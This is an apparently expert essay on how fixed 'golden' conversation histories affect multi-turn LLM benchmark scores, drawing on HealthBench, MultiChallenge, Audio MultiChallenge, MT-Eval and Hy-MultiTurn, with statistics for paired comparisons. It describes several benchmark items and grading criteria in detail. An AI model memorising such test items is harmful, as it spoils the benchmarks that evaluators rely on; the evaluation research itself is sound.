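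On 159 of the tasks, annotators also compared replies in pairs. The judges with an answer key correlated only weakly with the annotators' preferences (0.33). A judge without one, adapted from MT-Bench, did worse than chance (−0.17) and tended to favour machine-written text. So a curated reply may be as valuable for grading as for filling the history.

### HealthBench: one scored reply and a list of criteria

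HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses final-turn scoring. The model's task is to give the best possible response to the user's last message, according to OpenAI's description quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The benchmark has 5,000 conversations with patients or health professionals. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the grading criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

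As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and the grader marks it as met or not met. The grader is another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the criteria give 7 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −5 for recommending an unsafe dose of a painkiller. A reply that advises calling an ambulance but also recommends the unsafe dose gets 2 out of a possible 10 points.

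*ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring "compensatory", because good points can make up for bad ones. MT-Bench-101 instead scores a dialogue by its worst reply, so better replies in other turns can't make up for it. Either method can be used with a fixed history. A tester could average the turn scores in MT-Bench-101, or fail any HealthBench reply that recommends something dangerous.

HealthBench's histories are fixed, but they may not be golden. A pipeline of language models wrote most of the conversations, and the filters that *Medmarks* lists checked for relevance, realism and self-consistency, but not for whether the assistant's earlier medical advice was correct. Physicians wrote the criteria after reading the conversation, so the criteria could reward a reply for correcting earlier bad advice, which a golden history wouldn't contain.

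OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research. Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that physicians wrote the conversations and took part in several levels of scoring. Physicians also answered the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that their replies scored 43.7 at launch, compared with 48.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model inside a product for clinicians. The Decoder cautions that OpenAI built the benchmark itself.

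### Who writes the replies, and who checks them

Human repair is slow. Each MTRAG conversation took 30 to 60 minutes, so the 126 that reached review required 63 to 126 hours of skilled work, not counting the review.

Katsis and colleagues also tried to automate the work by generating 200 synthetic conversations from the same documents. As the conversations got longer, the user's questions became more repetitive and the assistant invented more facts. Unanswerable questions were also hard to generate, because the documents usually contained at least part of an answer. Long golden histories therefore need the most human checking, and they also take the most work to check.

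For maths and logic, the tester can start from a problem with a known solution, as Bai and colleagues did for their reasoning puzzles. For questions about documents, a checker can compare the reply with the passages. Medical or legal advice needs a specialist to check it, even if several laypeople agree on the answer.

A model that helps build the test may gain an advantage in it. Kuo and colleagues used BreeXe-8x7B to choose among candidate questions. It later scored close to GPT-4o-mini on their writing tasks, and they suspect it had picked questions that suited it. Katsis and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding Mixtral 8×7B, which had drafted the answers, and testing a larger version instead.

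### Reasoning that a written history lacks

A curated reply has no reasoning behind it. Whether this matters depends first on whether the model would have had its earlier reasoning in context during a normal conversation.

Some models don't normally receive their reasoning from earlier turns. For its Qwen3 models, Qwen tells programmers to include reasoning only in the final round, unless a task needs several tool calls in a row. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation that carries over the visible messages but not the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the company trained its models to do without old reasoning in typical conversations. A golden history therefore gives such models everything they would normally receive.

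Other models do read their reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a setting that gives some models the available reasoning from all earlier turns. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that some Claude models keep all of it by default, while others keep only the last turn's.

Testers can't easily supply the missing reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the company's latest models, a block of encrypted reasoning works only if the messages before it are unchanged. If a tester edits one, the request fails or goes ahead without the reasoning. Anthropic added this check to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. A tester could instead attach the tested model's own reasoning to the curated reply, but in the flour conversation the model would then read an argument for 400 g followed by an answer of 300 g.

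Leaving the reasoning out is simpler, and Anthropic's models accept histories without it, but tool use can complicate this. Google's *Thought signatures* warns that Gemini 3 models return an error if a tool call is sent back without its encrypted signature.

Three experiments with Qwen models suggest that dropping old reasoning lowers scores only modestly and sometimes raises them. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping old reasoning improved scores on a multi-turn test of tool use by about 2–5%. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), keeping it made the average outcome worse in three of four kinds of conversation.

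The third experiment, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), suggests one reason models can manage without their old reasoning. Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when it could read its old reasoning and about 8,300 when it couldn't, so it seems to have worked things out again. Writing new reasoning had a large effect on its results, and keeping the old reasoning had a smaller one.

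In one exception, the experimenters used plain text instead of the chat format, and the model mostly stopped reasoning when the history contained only commands, as if it were copying the pattern. Testers should therefore check how the chat format handles a reply that has no reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts models, notes that Qwen's official format can insert an empty reasoning block before each such reply, which might encourage the same kind of copying.

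The practical course is to leave old reasoning out for every model, let each model reason before the scored reply, and report both settings. A tester who compares golden histories with self-generated ones should remove the reasoning from the self-generated ones too. Otherwise the golden histories have both better replies and no reasoning, and the tester can't tell which one caused the gap in scores.

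## What does a shared history make comparable?

Human checking makes golden histories expensive, so a tester might prefer to replay only the recorded user turns and let the tested model write the replies, but this risks conversation drift. Suppose the assistant in the recording suggests three dinners, and the user asks for the second one without dairy. If the tested model suggests only one dinner, the user's message makes no sense. If it suggests three different dinners, the message refers to a different dish, and a grading criterion written for the recorded dish no longer fits.

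Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) chose a fixed history for *Audio MultiChallenge* because, they warn, even a slight departure in the model's first reply can invalidate the recorded messages that follow and the criteria for grading the answers.

*Tokengeist* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often drift occurs. In the study, a model rewrote the assistant's turns in recorded conversations where the assistant could use software tools, producing several candidates for each turn. In 16% to 20% of turns, every candidate was the wrong kind of reply, typically a tool call where the recorded assistant had asked the user for a missing detail. The user's next message would then have answered a question the model had not asked. The experimenters handled these turns by telling the model which kind of reply to write. Their figure covers only this kind of mismatch, so it probably understates drift as a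 whole.

### Audio MultiChallenge

Audio MultiChallenge tests models that take in speech directly. For the benchmark, 47 people recorded 452 conversations of three to eight turns, totaling about 15 hours of speech. Each person talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a clear mistake of the kind under test, then wrote criteria for the reply it should have given.

The conversations test four skills. The first is remembering a detail from an earlier turn, which in some cases is only a tone of voice or a background noise such as rain. The second is following an instruction throughout the conversation, and the third is standing by what the assistant said earlier when the user questions it. The fourth is keeping up with a speaker who changes a request while making it, for example from four of something to six.

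The benchmark scores the tested model's answer to the final turn. The user's turns are recorded speech, and the assistant's turns are text. Gosai and colleagues describe the assistant's turns as audited and free of errors, which makes the histories golden. A judge model, o4-mini, checks the answer against about four criteria per conversation, and the tested model passes only if its answer meets all of them.

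Under this strict rule, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the original test, passed only 54.65% of conversations, although it met 82.5% of the criteria in an average conversation. GPT-4o Audio Preview passed 25.4%, and the weakest model passed 9.3%. The Scale Labs leaderboard, run by the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, now lists a top score of 60.4%.

The number of turns did not clearly affect scores. Gosai and colleagues suggest that models can use the correct replies in a longer history as examples to follow. Errors also can't build up when a model writes only one reply, so the steady scores aren't evidence that these models would stay reliable in long conversations where they write every reply. The amount of speech mattered more. Models stayed consistent with earlier statements in 33.3% of conversations with under a minute of user speech, but in only 20.0% of those with three to five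 minutes. Memory for details declined less as the speech got longer, while instruction-following held steady or improved. Scores for handling spoken corrections fell sharply when user speech exceeded five minutes, though only six of the conversations testing this skill were that long.

### MultiChallenge and its six unlucky models

Audio MultiChallenge extends *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a text benchmark from the same company. *MultiChallenge* contains 273 histories of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message for the model to answer. One language model planned each conversation, and another played the user and tried to lead the assistant into a mistake. The researchers picked the assistant at random from six leading models of 2024. They sent conversations in which the assistant made a mistake to human annotators and discarded those that reached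 the turn limit without one.

Annotators changed about a quarter of the text in MultiChallenge's conversations. They checked that each conversation fitted its category, seemed realistic and made the six models fail for fair reasons. The listed checks don't include looking for errors in the assistant's earlier replies, so the histories are fixed but not necessarily golden.

Each history comes with a yes-or-no question for grading. In one conversation, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend is allergic to nuts and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The judge only has to say whether any recipe contains nuts. With such questions, a judge model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 40% when it judged from the conversation itself. The best of the six models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. The leaderboard's top score is now 82%, for GPT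 6.1 Sol.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of the six models failed it. As they acknowledge, this rule biases the test against those six. For example, suppose seven equally good models each fail half of the candidate items, independently of one another, and the results of six are used to select items under this rule. Those six would pass 38% of the selected items on average, while the seventh would still pass 50%.

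In this example, the 12-point gap comes entirely from the choice of items. Real models tend to find the same items hard, so the actual bias is probably smaller. Still, although every model reads the same histories, six models were used to help select them, and Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard page warns that comparing other models directly with those six may not be "strictly fair".

### Paired comparison

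Identical inputs also make it easier to tell a real difference between two models from luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. Another sample would have given a somewhat different result, and the *standard error* measures how much results typically vary for this reason. For the difference between models A and B, it is

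$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of items, σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across items, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. If the models answer separate samples of items, ρ is 0. If they answer the same items and tend to fail the same ones, ρ is positive and the standard error shrinks.

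For a model that passes half the items, the standard deviation of its pass/fail scores is 0.5. With 200 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.050 if each model has its own items. If they share the items and the correlation is 0.5, it falls to 0.035. The tester would need 400 separate items per model to match that precision. (Miller's worked example gives a smaller saving for the same correlation, a third of the variance, but the formula gives a half.)

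A table of results for two models on 200 shared items shows where the gain comes from.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 75 | 33 |
| A fails | 17 | 75 |

Model A passes 54% of the 200 items and model B passes 46%. They do equally well on 150 items, which therefore don't show which model is better. Of the other 50, A does better on 33 and B on 17. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. A tester who had only the two totals, and had to treat them as coming from separate items, would put the chance of a gap at least this large at about 11%.

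A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for many tests. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference was usually close to the variance of one model's own score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. These benchmarks mostly use separate questions rather than dialogues, but a fixed history with one scored reply is statistically equivalent to a question with a long prompt.

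Leaderboards don't always use the pairing. Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 54.65 ± 4.57 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.90 ± 4.58, and ranks them joint first because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. That rule is too cautious. The gap of 7.75 points would be 2.3 standard errors even if the two models had answered different conversations, and anything above 1.96 normally counts as significant. With shared conversations and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the gap would be 3.3 standard errors. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of two models that contributors talked to until the model failed, so the conversations may be biased against it, and pairing doesn't correct that bias.

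Small differences between models remain hard to detect even with pairing. If the correlation is 0.5, a test of 452 conversations has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.6 points. With MultiChallenge's 273 conversations, the difference would have to be 8.5 points for the same chance of detection. The current top three models on Audio MultiChallenge are within two points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

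Testers can reduce the noise further by having each model answer the same history several times and averaging the scores. Wang estimates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points before the difference counts as significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging the scores as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

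Tests with self-generated histories can use pairing too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives every model the same scenarios and the same simulated user, so a tester can compare two models scenario by scenario. But after a few turns, the two models may be dealing with quite different requests. This adds variation that the models do not share, which usually weakens the correlation between their scores. At a correlation of 0.2, a test would need 320 scenarios to be as precise as one with 200 shared histories and a correlation of 0.5.

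### Turns of one dialogue are not independent

When every turn is scored, counting each turn as a separate item overstates the amount of evidence. A model that knows little about tax law will probably do badly on all four turns of a conversation about it, so the fourth bad score adds little to what the first one showed.

Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. If *n* scores come in groups of *m*, and scores in the same group have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

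$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent scores. MT-Bench-101 has 4,208 turns in 1,388 dialogues, or about three per dialogue. If *r* is 0.3, the effective number is about 2,600. Longer dialogues lose more. MTRAG's 842 tasks come from only 110 conversations, and with the same assumed correlation they are worth about 280 independent tasks.

Miller's method doesn't require a guess at *r*. The tester subtracts B's score from A's at every turn, then subtracts the average difference from each difference. The tester adds up the resulting deviations within each dialogue and squares each total. Taking the square root of the sum of those squares and dividing it by the number of turns gives the standard error. If a dialogue is equally hard for both models, the subtraction cancels out its difficulty, so the differences may be less correlated within dialogues than the scores are.

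Ignoring the grouping can make the standard error much too small. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error for a model's score was three times the naive one. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for the test to detect reliably. When Kotawala allowed for the grouping of questions by subject, six were too small.

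A test with one score per dialogue avoids the problem of related turns, whether it scores only the final turn or, like MT-Bench-101, keeps only the lowest turn score. Scores from different dialogues may still be related. Each speaker in Audio MultiChallenge recorded nearly ten conversations on average, and a model that handles one speaker's accent poorly may fail several of that speaker's conversations.

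### Calls, waiting and repairs

Fixed histories also reduce the number of calls (requests to a language model) needed to test each new model. The table shows the number of calls for 300 six-turn conversations, not counting those to the judge.

| Design | Calls to the tested model | Calls to a simulated user | Can the turns of a conversation run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-turn scoring | 300 | 0 | Only one turn to run |
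| Every-turn scoring on golden context | 1,800 | 0 | Yes |
| Replayed user turns | 1,800 | 0 | No |
| Simulated user | 1,800 | 1,800 | No |

Fixed histories shorten the wait for results, but this is a modest advantage because the tester can run many simulated conversations in parallel. If every call takes ten seconds, a six-turn conversation with a simulated user lasts two minutes. The number of calls matters more, especially when the tester wants several answers to each item. Generating ten answers to each final message requires 3,000 calls to the tested model, whereas running ten conversations for each scenario requires 36,000 calls to the tested model and the simulated user combined.

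This saving has to be weighed against the time it takes to write the histories. Trained annotators took 73.6 minutes on average to turn a machine-written draft into a finished MultiChallenge item, and 154.4 minutes to write one from scratch. At the faster rate, 273 items take about 335 hours. The histories only have to be written once, however many models are tested, so they suit a public leaderboard better than a single comparison of two models.

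A fixed-history test is also easier to repair. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised the judge's agreement with human raters by more than five percentage points. They also revised 54 of the 273 tasks to make the grading less ambiguous, then tested the latest models on the revised benchmark. If only the grading question has changed, a tester can give the old replies to the new judge.

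Testers can regrade stored conversations with a simulated user in the same way, but the two methods differ when the conversation itself has a fault. If testers correct a user message at turn 2 of a fixed history, they need new replies only to the scored messages from that point on, which in a final-turn test means one reply. In a live conversation, they have to rerun everything after turn 2, in order. A written history also stays usable, while a simulated user depends on a model that may be withdrawn. ImpactBench uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its simulated user, and if Anthropic withdraws that model, later models won't be able to talk to the same user.

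### The same inputs, but not equally natural ones

In the notation for golden-context scores, the difference between two models is

$$S_{\text{gold}}(A) - S_{\text{gold}}(B) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\,[\,s(\pi_A(h), h) - s(\pi_B(h), h)\,]$$

Each score difference compares replies from models A and B to the same history *h*. If A scores reliably higher, it writes better replies than B to histories like these, by this grader's criteria.

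OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scored 13.8% higher on Audio MultiChallenge than its predecessor, and presents this as a sign of stronger "control in live conversations". In that test, each model wrote a single reply to each recorded history, so the scores don't directly measure how well either model controls a live conversation.

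The histories may also suit some models better than others. In one MultiChallenge conversation, the assistant tells the user to register a new e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. Once it is connected, the user suggests that all that's left is to choose a book. The model should point out that the user still has to register the device. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues call this skill self-coherence, but the model under test never gave the original instructions. Gupta and colleagues similarly describe another MultiChallenge task as editing a model's "own responses", although an older model or a human annotator wrote them.

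A golden-context test compares models on the same history, but that history may be more natural for one model than for another. A model whose normal replies resemble those in the history can continue much as usual, while another has to continue from a style, level of detail or plan it would not have chosen. Chen and colleagues found that results on reused histories depend on which model produced the histories.

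## How much does a fixed history change scores, and why?

A tester can measure the effect of a fixed history by asking a model the same questions twice, once with its own earlier replies in the history and once with replies prepared in advance. *MT-Eval* included such a comparison in January 2024, with models much weaker than today's. Its 168 dialogues contain four kinds of task. In Recollection, the model has to keep to something the user said at the start. In Expansion, it does a series of separate jobs on one document, such as translating a paragraph and then listing the places it mentions. In Refinement, the user keeps adding requirements to a single job, and in Follow-up, the user asks about the assistant's last reply.

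The researchers ran five models on golden histories for the first three kinds, using replies that GPT-4 had written and people had verified. Scores are out of 10.

| Model | Recollection: own history | Golden | Refinement: own history | Golden | Expansion: own history | Golden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 9.07 | 9.20 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 7.15 | 6.70 | 6.87 |
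| Qwen-14B | 4.43 | 7.00 | 6.11 | 6.95 | 7.58 | 7.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 7.38 | 6.98 | 7.02 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 3.21 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 7.17 | 7.42 | 7.47 |

The Recollection figures cover only the half of that task in which the model has to follow a standing rule for ten turns. In the other half, it sorts documents into categories. Mixtral scored 3.21 on the standing rule, 9.13 on sorting documents, and 6.17 on Recollection as a whole.

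One of the 14 standing rules forbids commas. In one dialogue the user states this rule and then asks whether the Mona Lisa is Leonardo's most recognised piece. Vicuna, Qwen and Mixtral all began their answers with "Yes" and a comma. In a self-generated history that reply remains in the context as an example of an answer with commas, while the golden history has a comma-free answer in its place.

Golden histories almost erased the differences in Recollection scores between the four open models (those whose weights anyone can download). The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 2.04 points when each model used its own history and 0.32 points with golden histories. In Refinement, Mixtral scored highest of the four when each used its own history, but Mistral scored highest with the golden one.

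*MT-Eval* also tested each standing rule without a conversation, by putting the rule and the question in a single message. The four open models averaged 7.08 this way, about the same as their 7.18 on golden histories and well above their 4.38 on histories containing their own replies. A tester who saw only the golden scores would have missed most of the difficulty these models had in keeping to a rule over ten turns.

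### When the turns are independent

Expansion scores rose by only 0.04 to 0.17 points. Each turn is a new task on the original document, so the quality of earlier replies has little effect on it.

*SysBench* (2024) found a similar pattern. It tests whether models obey a system message, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The user's requests build on one another in 356 of its 500 five-turn conversations and are independent in the other 144. Replacing a model's earlier replies with correct ones helped more clearly when the requests built on one another. When they were independent, scores changed by about as much as they did at the first turn, where there is no earlier reply to replace and any change is due to chance.

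The questions that test *MT-Eval*'s standing rules are also independent, yet golden replies helped a great deal there, perhaps because the rules differ from those in *SysBench*. A ban on commas applies to every answer, so every golden reply demonstrates it. A system message in *SysBench* contains several rules, but only two or three apply to a typical request, so an earlier reply may not demonstrate the rule that matters now.

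### Seventeen models and three kinds of history

Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, ran a similar experiment on 17 recent models, counting some models twice because they ran them with and without extended reasoning. The conversations are in Chinese, and the experiment used three kinds of task:

- **Early constraints.** At turn 2 of one conversation, the user complains of cat hair on the couch. After more than forty turns about skincare, television and yoga, the user asks for ten flowers for the home and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats.
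- **Changing values.** A user planning a subscription service sets the basic monthly fee at 99, lowers it to 79, raises it to 129 and goes back to 99, while also changing the discount and several other figures. The last message asks for the final price plan.
- **Withholding action.** A drug company's user lists the formal events that would justify quarantining a batch. None of them happens, but the user then asks for a table of quarantine actions because a manager wants one. The model should report what is known and leave out the actions.

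Each model answered the last message after three histories. One contained the model's own replies, another contained replies by GPT-5.5, and the third was a user-only history, with the assistant's replies blanked or removed. Ye and colleagues mention no human check of GPT-5.5's replies, so the GPT-5.5 history is fixed but not necessarily golden. The score is the weighted share of grading criteria that the answer meets. For early constraints and withholding action, the score is zero if the central conclusion is wrong.

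| Task | Own history | GPT-5.5's replies | User-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early constraints | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Changing values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Withholding action | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

GPT-5.5's replies raised the average score over the three tasks from 54.0 to 61.5. (*Hy-MultiTurn* gives the second figure as 68.0, which does not match its results for the three tasks.) The average is a poor predictor of the effect on another test, since the change ranged from a 14-point gain to a slight loss.

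As in *MT-Eval*, the shared history brought the models' scores closer together. On early constraints, the gap between the best and worst model fell from 64.8 points to 31.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 13.8 to 54.3, moving it from last place to sixth.

Some models scored lower with GPT-5.5's replies in the history. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 78.6 to 66.3 on early constraints, and from first place to fourth. But each score comes from one run of 34 or 35 conversations with one LLM judge, and Gemini's first score seems to have been high by chance. On the main leaderboard, where the models also read their own replies in this task, Gemini averaged 68.0 over three runs and three judges, less than two points above its score with GPT-5.5's replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 19.2 on the leaderboard, so its rise is much too large to be explained by an unusually low first score.

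Eight of the 17 models lost points on withholding action. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 67.4 to 55.6, and Kimi K2.5 with reasoning fell from 63.2 to 50.3, while others gained up to eight points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the source of the history matters little for this task. The conditions for action are usually explicit, and the models fail because they tend to produce the table anyway. The averages support that view, but 35 conversations and one run are too few to rule out real effects in opposite directions for particular models.

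### Removing the model's own errors

A fixed history can raise a score in at least three ways. It removes the model's own errors, provides good replies to use as examples, and may restate facts or rules the model needs later. The user-only history helps separate these effects because it removes the model's errors without putting good replies in their place.

On changing values, the score was 75.1 with the user-only history and 75.4 with the history containing GPT-5.5's replies. Nearly the whole gain therefore came from removing the model's own replies. A shorter input can't be the main reason, since scores were just as high with GPT-5.5's replies included.

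The three models that gained the least fit this explanation. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already scored about 85 or more on their own histories, and using GPT-5.5's replies as the history raised their scores by at most 0.4 points. The other 14 models gained between 7 and 30 points. *MT-Eval* likewise attributes GPT-4's small gains to its having made few errors to remove. Its evidence is weaker, because the golden replies were GPT-4's own outputs after checking, so the two histories may have been nearly the same. Claude Opus 4.6 avoids this problem, since its score barely changed even when the replies came from another company's model.

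Ye and colleagues blame the models' summaries, which can preserve an old price or add half-finished plans that later compete with the right answer. Old prices alone can't explain the gap, because they also appear in the user's messages, and GPT-5.5 presumably repeated some of them when they were current. The gap more likely came from figures that were already wrong when the model wrote them, or from plans the user hadn't asked for.

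Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.1 on its own history in this task, 65.0 with GPT-5.5's replies and 73.9 with no past replies. Even a stronger model's replies seem to have lowered its score. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise reports that models partly recover on multi-turn maths problems when they no longer see their past replies, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds that editing those replies changes later results.

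*MT-Eval* also examines the causes of 200 poor replies, ten from each of five models in each of the four tasks. These were the replies whose scores had dropped the most compared with a single-message version of the question. In 96 of them (48%), earlier errors had misled the model. In a typical case, the model picked the wrong paragraph of a document at the first turn and then carried out every later instruction on that paragraph. In another 99, the model had ignored an earlier instruction, and in five the grader was at fault. Because the sample contained only the worst cases, the 48% is not an estimate of how often errors spread in ordinary use.

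*Breaking Contextual Inertia*, a more recent paper, puts the share higher, tracing at least 70% of multi-turn errors to earlier replies. It divides those replies into ones that are plainly wrong and ones that look correct but give a misleading background for information that arrives later. A golden history would replace both kinds, so the term "error removal" is slightly too narrow.

Counts of this kind can't prove that earlier errors cause later ones. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos, with the clues spread over several turns. It counted only questions that the same model answered correctly when it received everything at once. Final accuracy was 75.3% when the model had committed to no wrong answer earlier, and 34.6% when it had committed to wrong answers at four or more turns. But a model is likely to give wrong answers both early and late on a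 question it can only just answer, even if the early ones do no harm.

Munnangi and Savage (2026) faced the same problem in *ThReadMed-QA*, which uses medical questions from Reddit. Across five models, a wrong reply was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely when the previous reply was also wrong. To find out whether this was due to the models' own errors or to harder questions, they designed a second test that replaces the model's earlier replies with physicians' answers and keeps everything else the same.

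That test holds the patient and the questions constant, but it changes how well the conversation fits together. Each patient wrote the follow-up questions after reading the physician's answers, so if a model answers differently, those questions may no longer fit, a problem called conversation drift. Restoring the physician's answers removes the drift as well as any medical errors. Drift matters less for changing values, because the user's messages contain the whole chain of prices regardless of the assistant's replies.

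### Good replies as examples

Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in their input, without further training. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A golden history contains one worked example for every turn it covers, even if nobody meant it to teach the model anything.

*MT-Eval*'s Refinement scores suggest that golden replies help by serving as examples. Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral scored between 0.37 and 0.49 points higher on golden histories than when given all the requirements in a single message. The single message contained no earlier model errors, so removing errors can't explain the difference. The golden replies must have helped in some other way, unless the condensed instructions were harder to follow.

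In one Refinement dialogue, the user asks for a summary of a story about a chef, then asks the model to focus on her quest, use at most 30 words, write in the first person and include some metaphors. The sixth message forbids three names. The golden history already contains a summary that meets the five earlier requirements, so the model only has to keep the names out. A model with its own history has to start from the last summary it wrote. In a similar dialogue, a model met the latest requirements but no longer met earlier ones for metaphor, alliteration and sentence length.

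The clearest test of the example effect is in *MT-Eval*, where models sorted a document into one of 13 categories after a history of four or nine other documents, labeled either correctly or at random. The table also gives each model's score on its own history from the main test, which is only roughly comparable because those dialogues ran from the first turn to the tenth.

| Model | Own history | No history | Correct labels | Random labels |
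|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79% | 75% | 81% | 45% |
| Qwen-14B | 80% | 94% | 94% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 94% | 96% | 75% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 91% | 88% | 95% | 57% |

On this task, compared with no history, correct labels raised the average by four points and random labels lowered it by 22. Random labels are an extreme case, since about twelve in thirteen would be wrong, and few models' own histories are that bad. The harm also grew as random labels accumulated, with Vicuna's accuracy falling from 62% after four randomly labelled documents to 28% after nine.

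Qwen scored 14 points higher with correct labels than with its own history, but no higher than with no history, so its whole gain seems to have come from removing errors. Mixtral scored higher with correct labels than in either of the other conditions, so it probably also benefited from the examples themselves, although differences of a few points could be chance.

Scores stayed about the same when the researchers left out every document from the category they were testing, so the models weren't simply finding a similar document and copying its label. A curated history with no errors can still lead a weak model to the wrong answer if its examples are all alike. When the history contained only correctly labelled documents from a single wrong category, Vicuna fell from 81% to 70% and Qwen from 94% to 86%.

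A model's own replies can also serve as examples. In *MT-Eval*'s Follow-up task, all 11 models in the full benchmark scored higher with their own conversation than with a single self-contained question, by 0.02 to 0.79 points. In one dialogue, David has three sisters with one brother each. Without the conversation, the smallest Qwen model multiplied three by one and answered that David has three brothers. After several turns on the puzzle, it correctly explained that David is the only brother, although it then miscounted in a second version where each sister has two brothers. Replacing a model's own history with a fixed one removes useful work as well as mistakes.

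### Scores that rise from turn to turn

If models learn the task from a golden history, their scores should rise as the dialogue gets longer. Bai and colleagues saw this in MT-Bench-101. Averaged over the models, scores rose from turn to turn in separate input, instruction clarification and proactive interaction, and models also did better at later turns in mathematical reasoning. They call the improvement "illusory" because the models were picking up the style and response pattern of the curated replies.

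To check this, Bai and colleagues ran ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, on the "separate input" and "instruction clarification" tasks, using both golden histories and the model's own. Its scores rose over the turns with golden histories but gradually fell with its own. They attribute the fall to earlier errors accumulating and spreading.

The separate input and instruction clarification tasks are well suited to copying from the golden history. In separate input, the assistant asks for the missing material at turn 1 and applies the same instruction to one item after another from turn 2, so by turn 3 the history shows exactly what to do with an item. In instruction clarification, the curated replies follow one style from the start. General reasoning has no fixed pattern to copy, and its scores tended to fall as the problems became more complex.

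The comparison covers one model and two tasks chosen for their regular patterns. It can't separate the effect of adding correct examples from the effect of removing errors, because the golden history does both at once. The rise in scores at later turns on golden histories is better evidence for copying. These histories contain no errors at any turn, so removing errors can't explain why scores are higher at turn 4 than at turn 2, though easier questions at later turns could. Recent models copy too. *OmniAssistBench* found that giving models correct answers as their history helped, though not always clearly, and that the models quickly adopted the format of those answers.

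The rising line is "illusory" if it is read as proof that a model gets better in long conversations. The later scores still measure a narrower skill, continuing a task after being shown how to do it. A user would benefit from that skill only if the assistant got the first item right, because otherwise it would not have the example.

Copying is also unreliable. In one separate-input dialogue, the user asks the assistant to turn commands into polite requests. The history shows "Tell me the time" rewritten as a polite question. When the user then writes "Tell me your name", the model apologises for being rude and offers its help. The judge gave this reply 2 out of 10.

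### Good replies that restate what matters

On the early-constraint task, GPT-5.5's replies raised the average score from 44.3 to 53.4, while the user-only history lowered it to 41.2. Since removing the models' own replies didn't raise the score by itself, something in GPT-5.5's replies must have helped.

Ye and colleagues think repetition explains the change in scores. When a user mentions cat hair or a shellfish allergy in passing, a strong assistant restates the remark as an explicit condition, such as recommending only plants that are safe for pets. The model under test can recognise the condition much more easily in that reply than in the user's passing remark. A user-only history still contains the fact, but not the reply that marks it as important.

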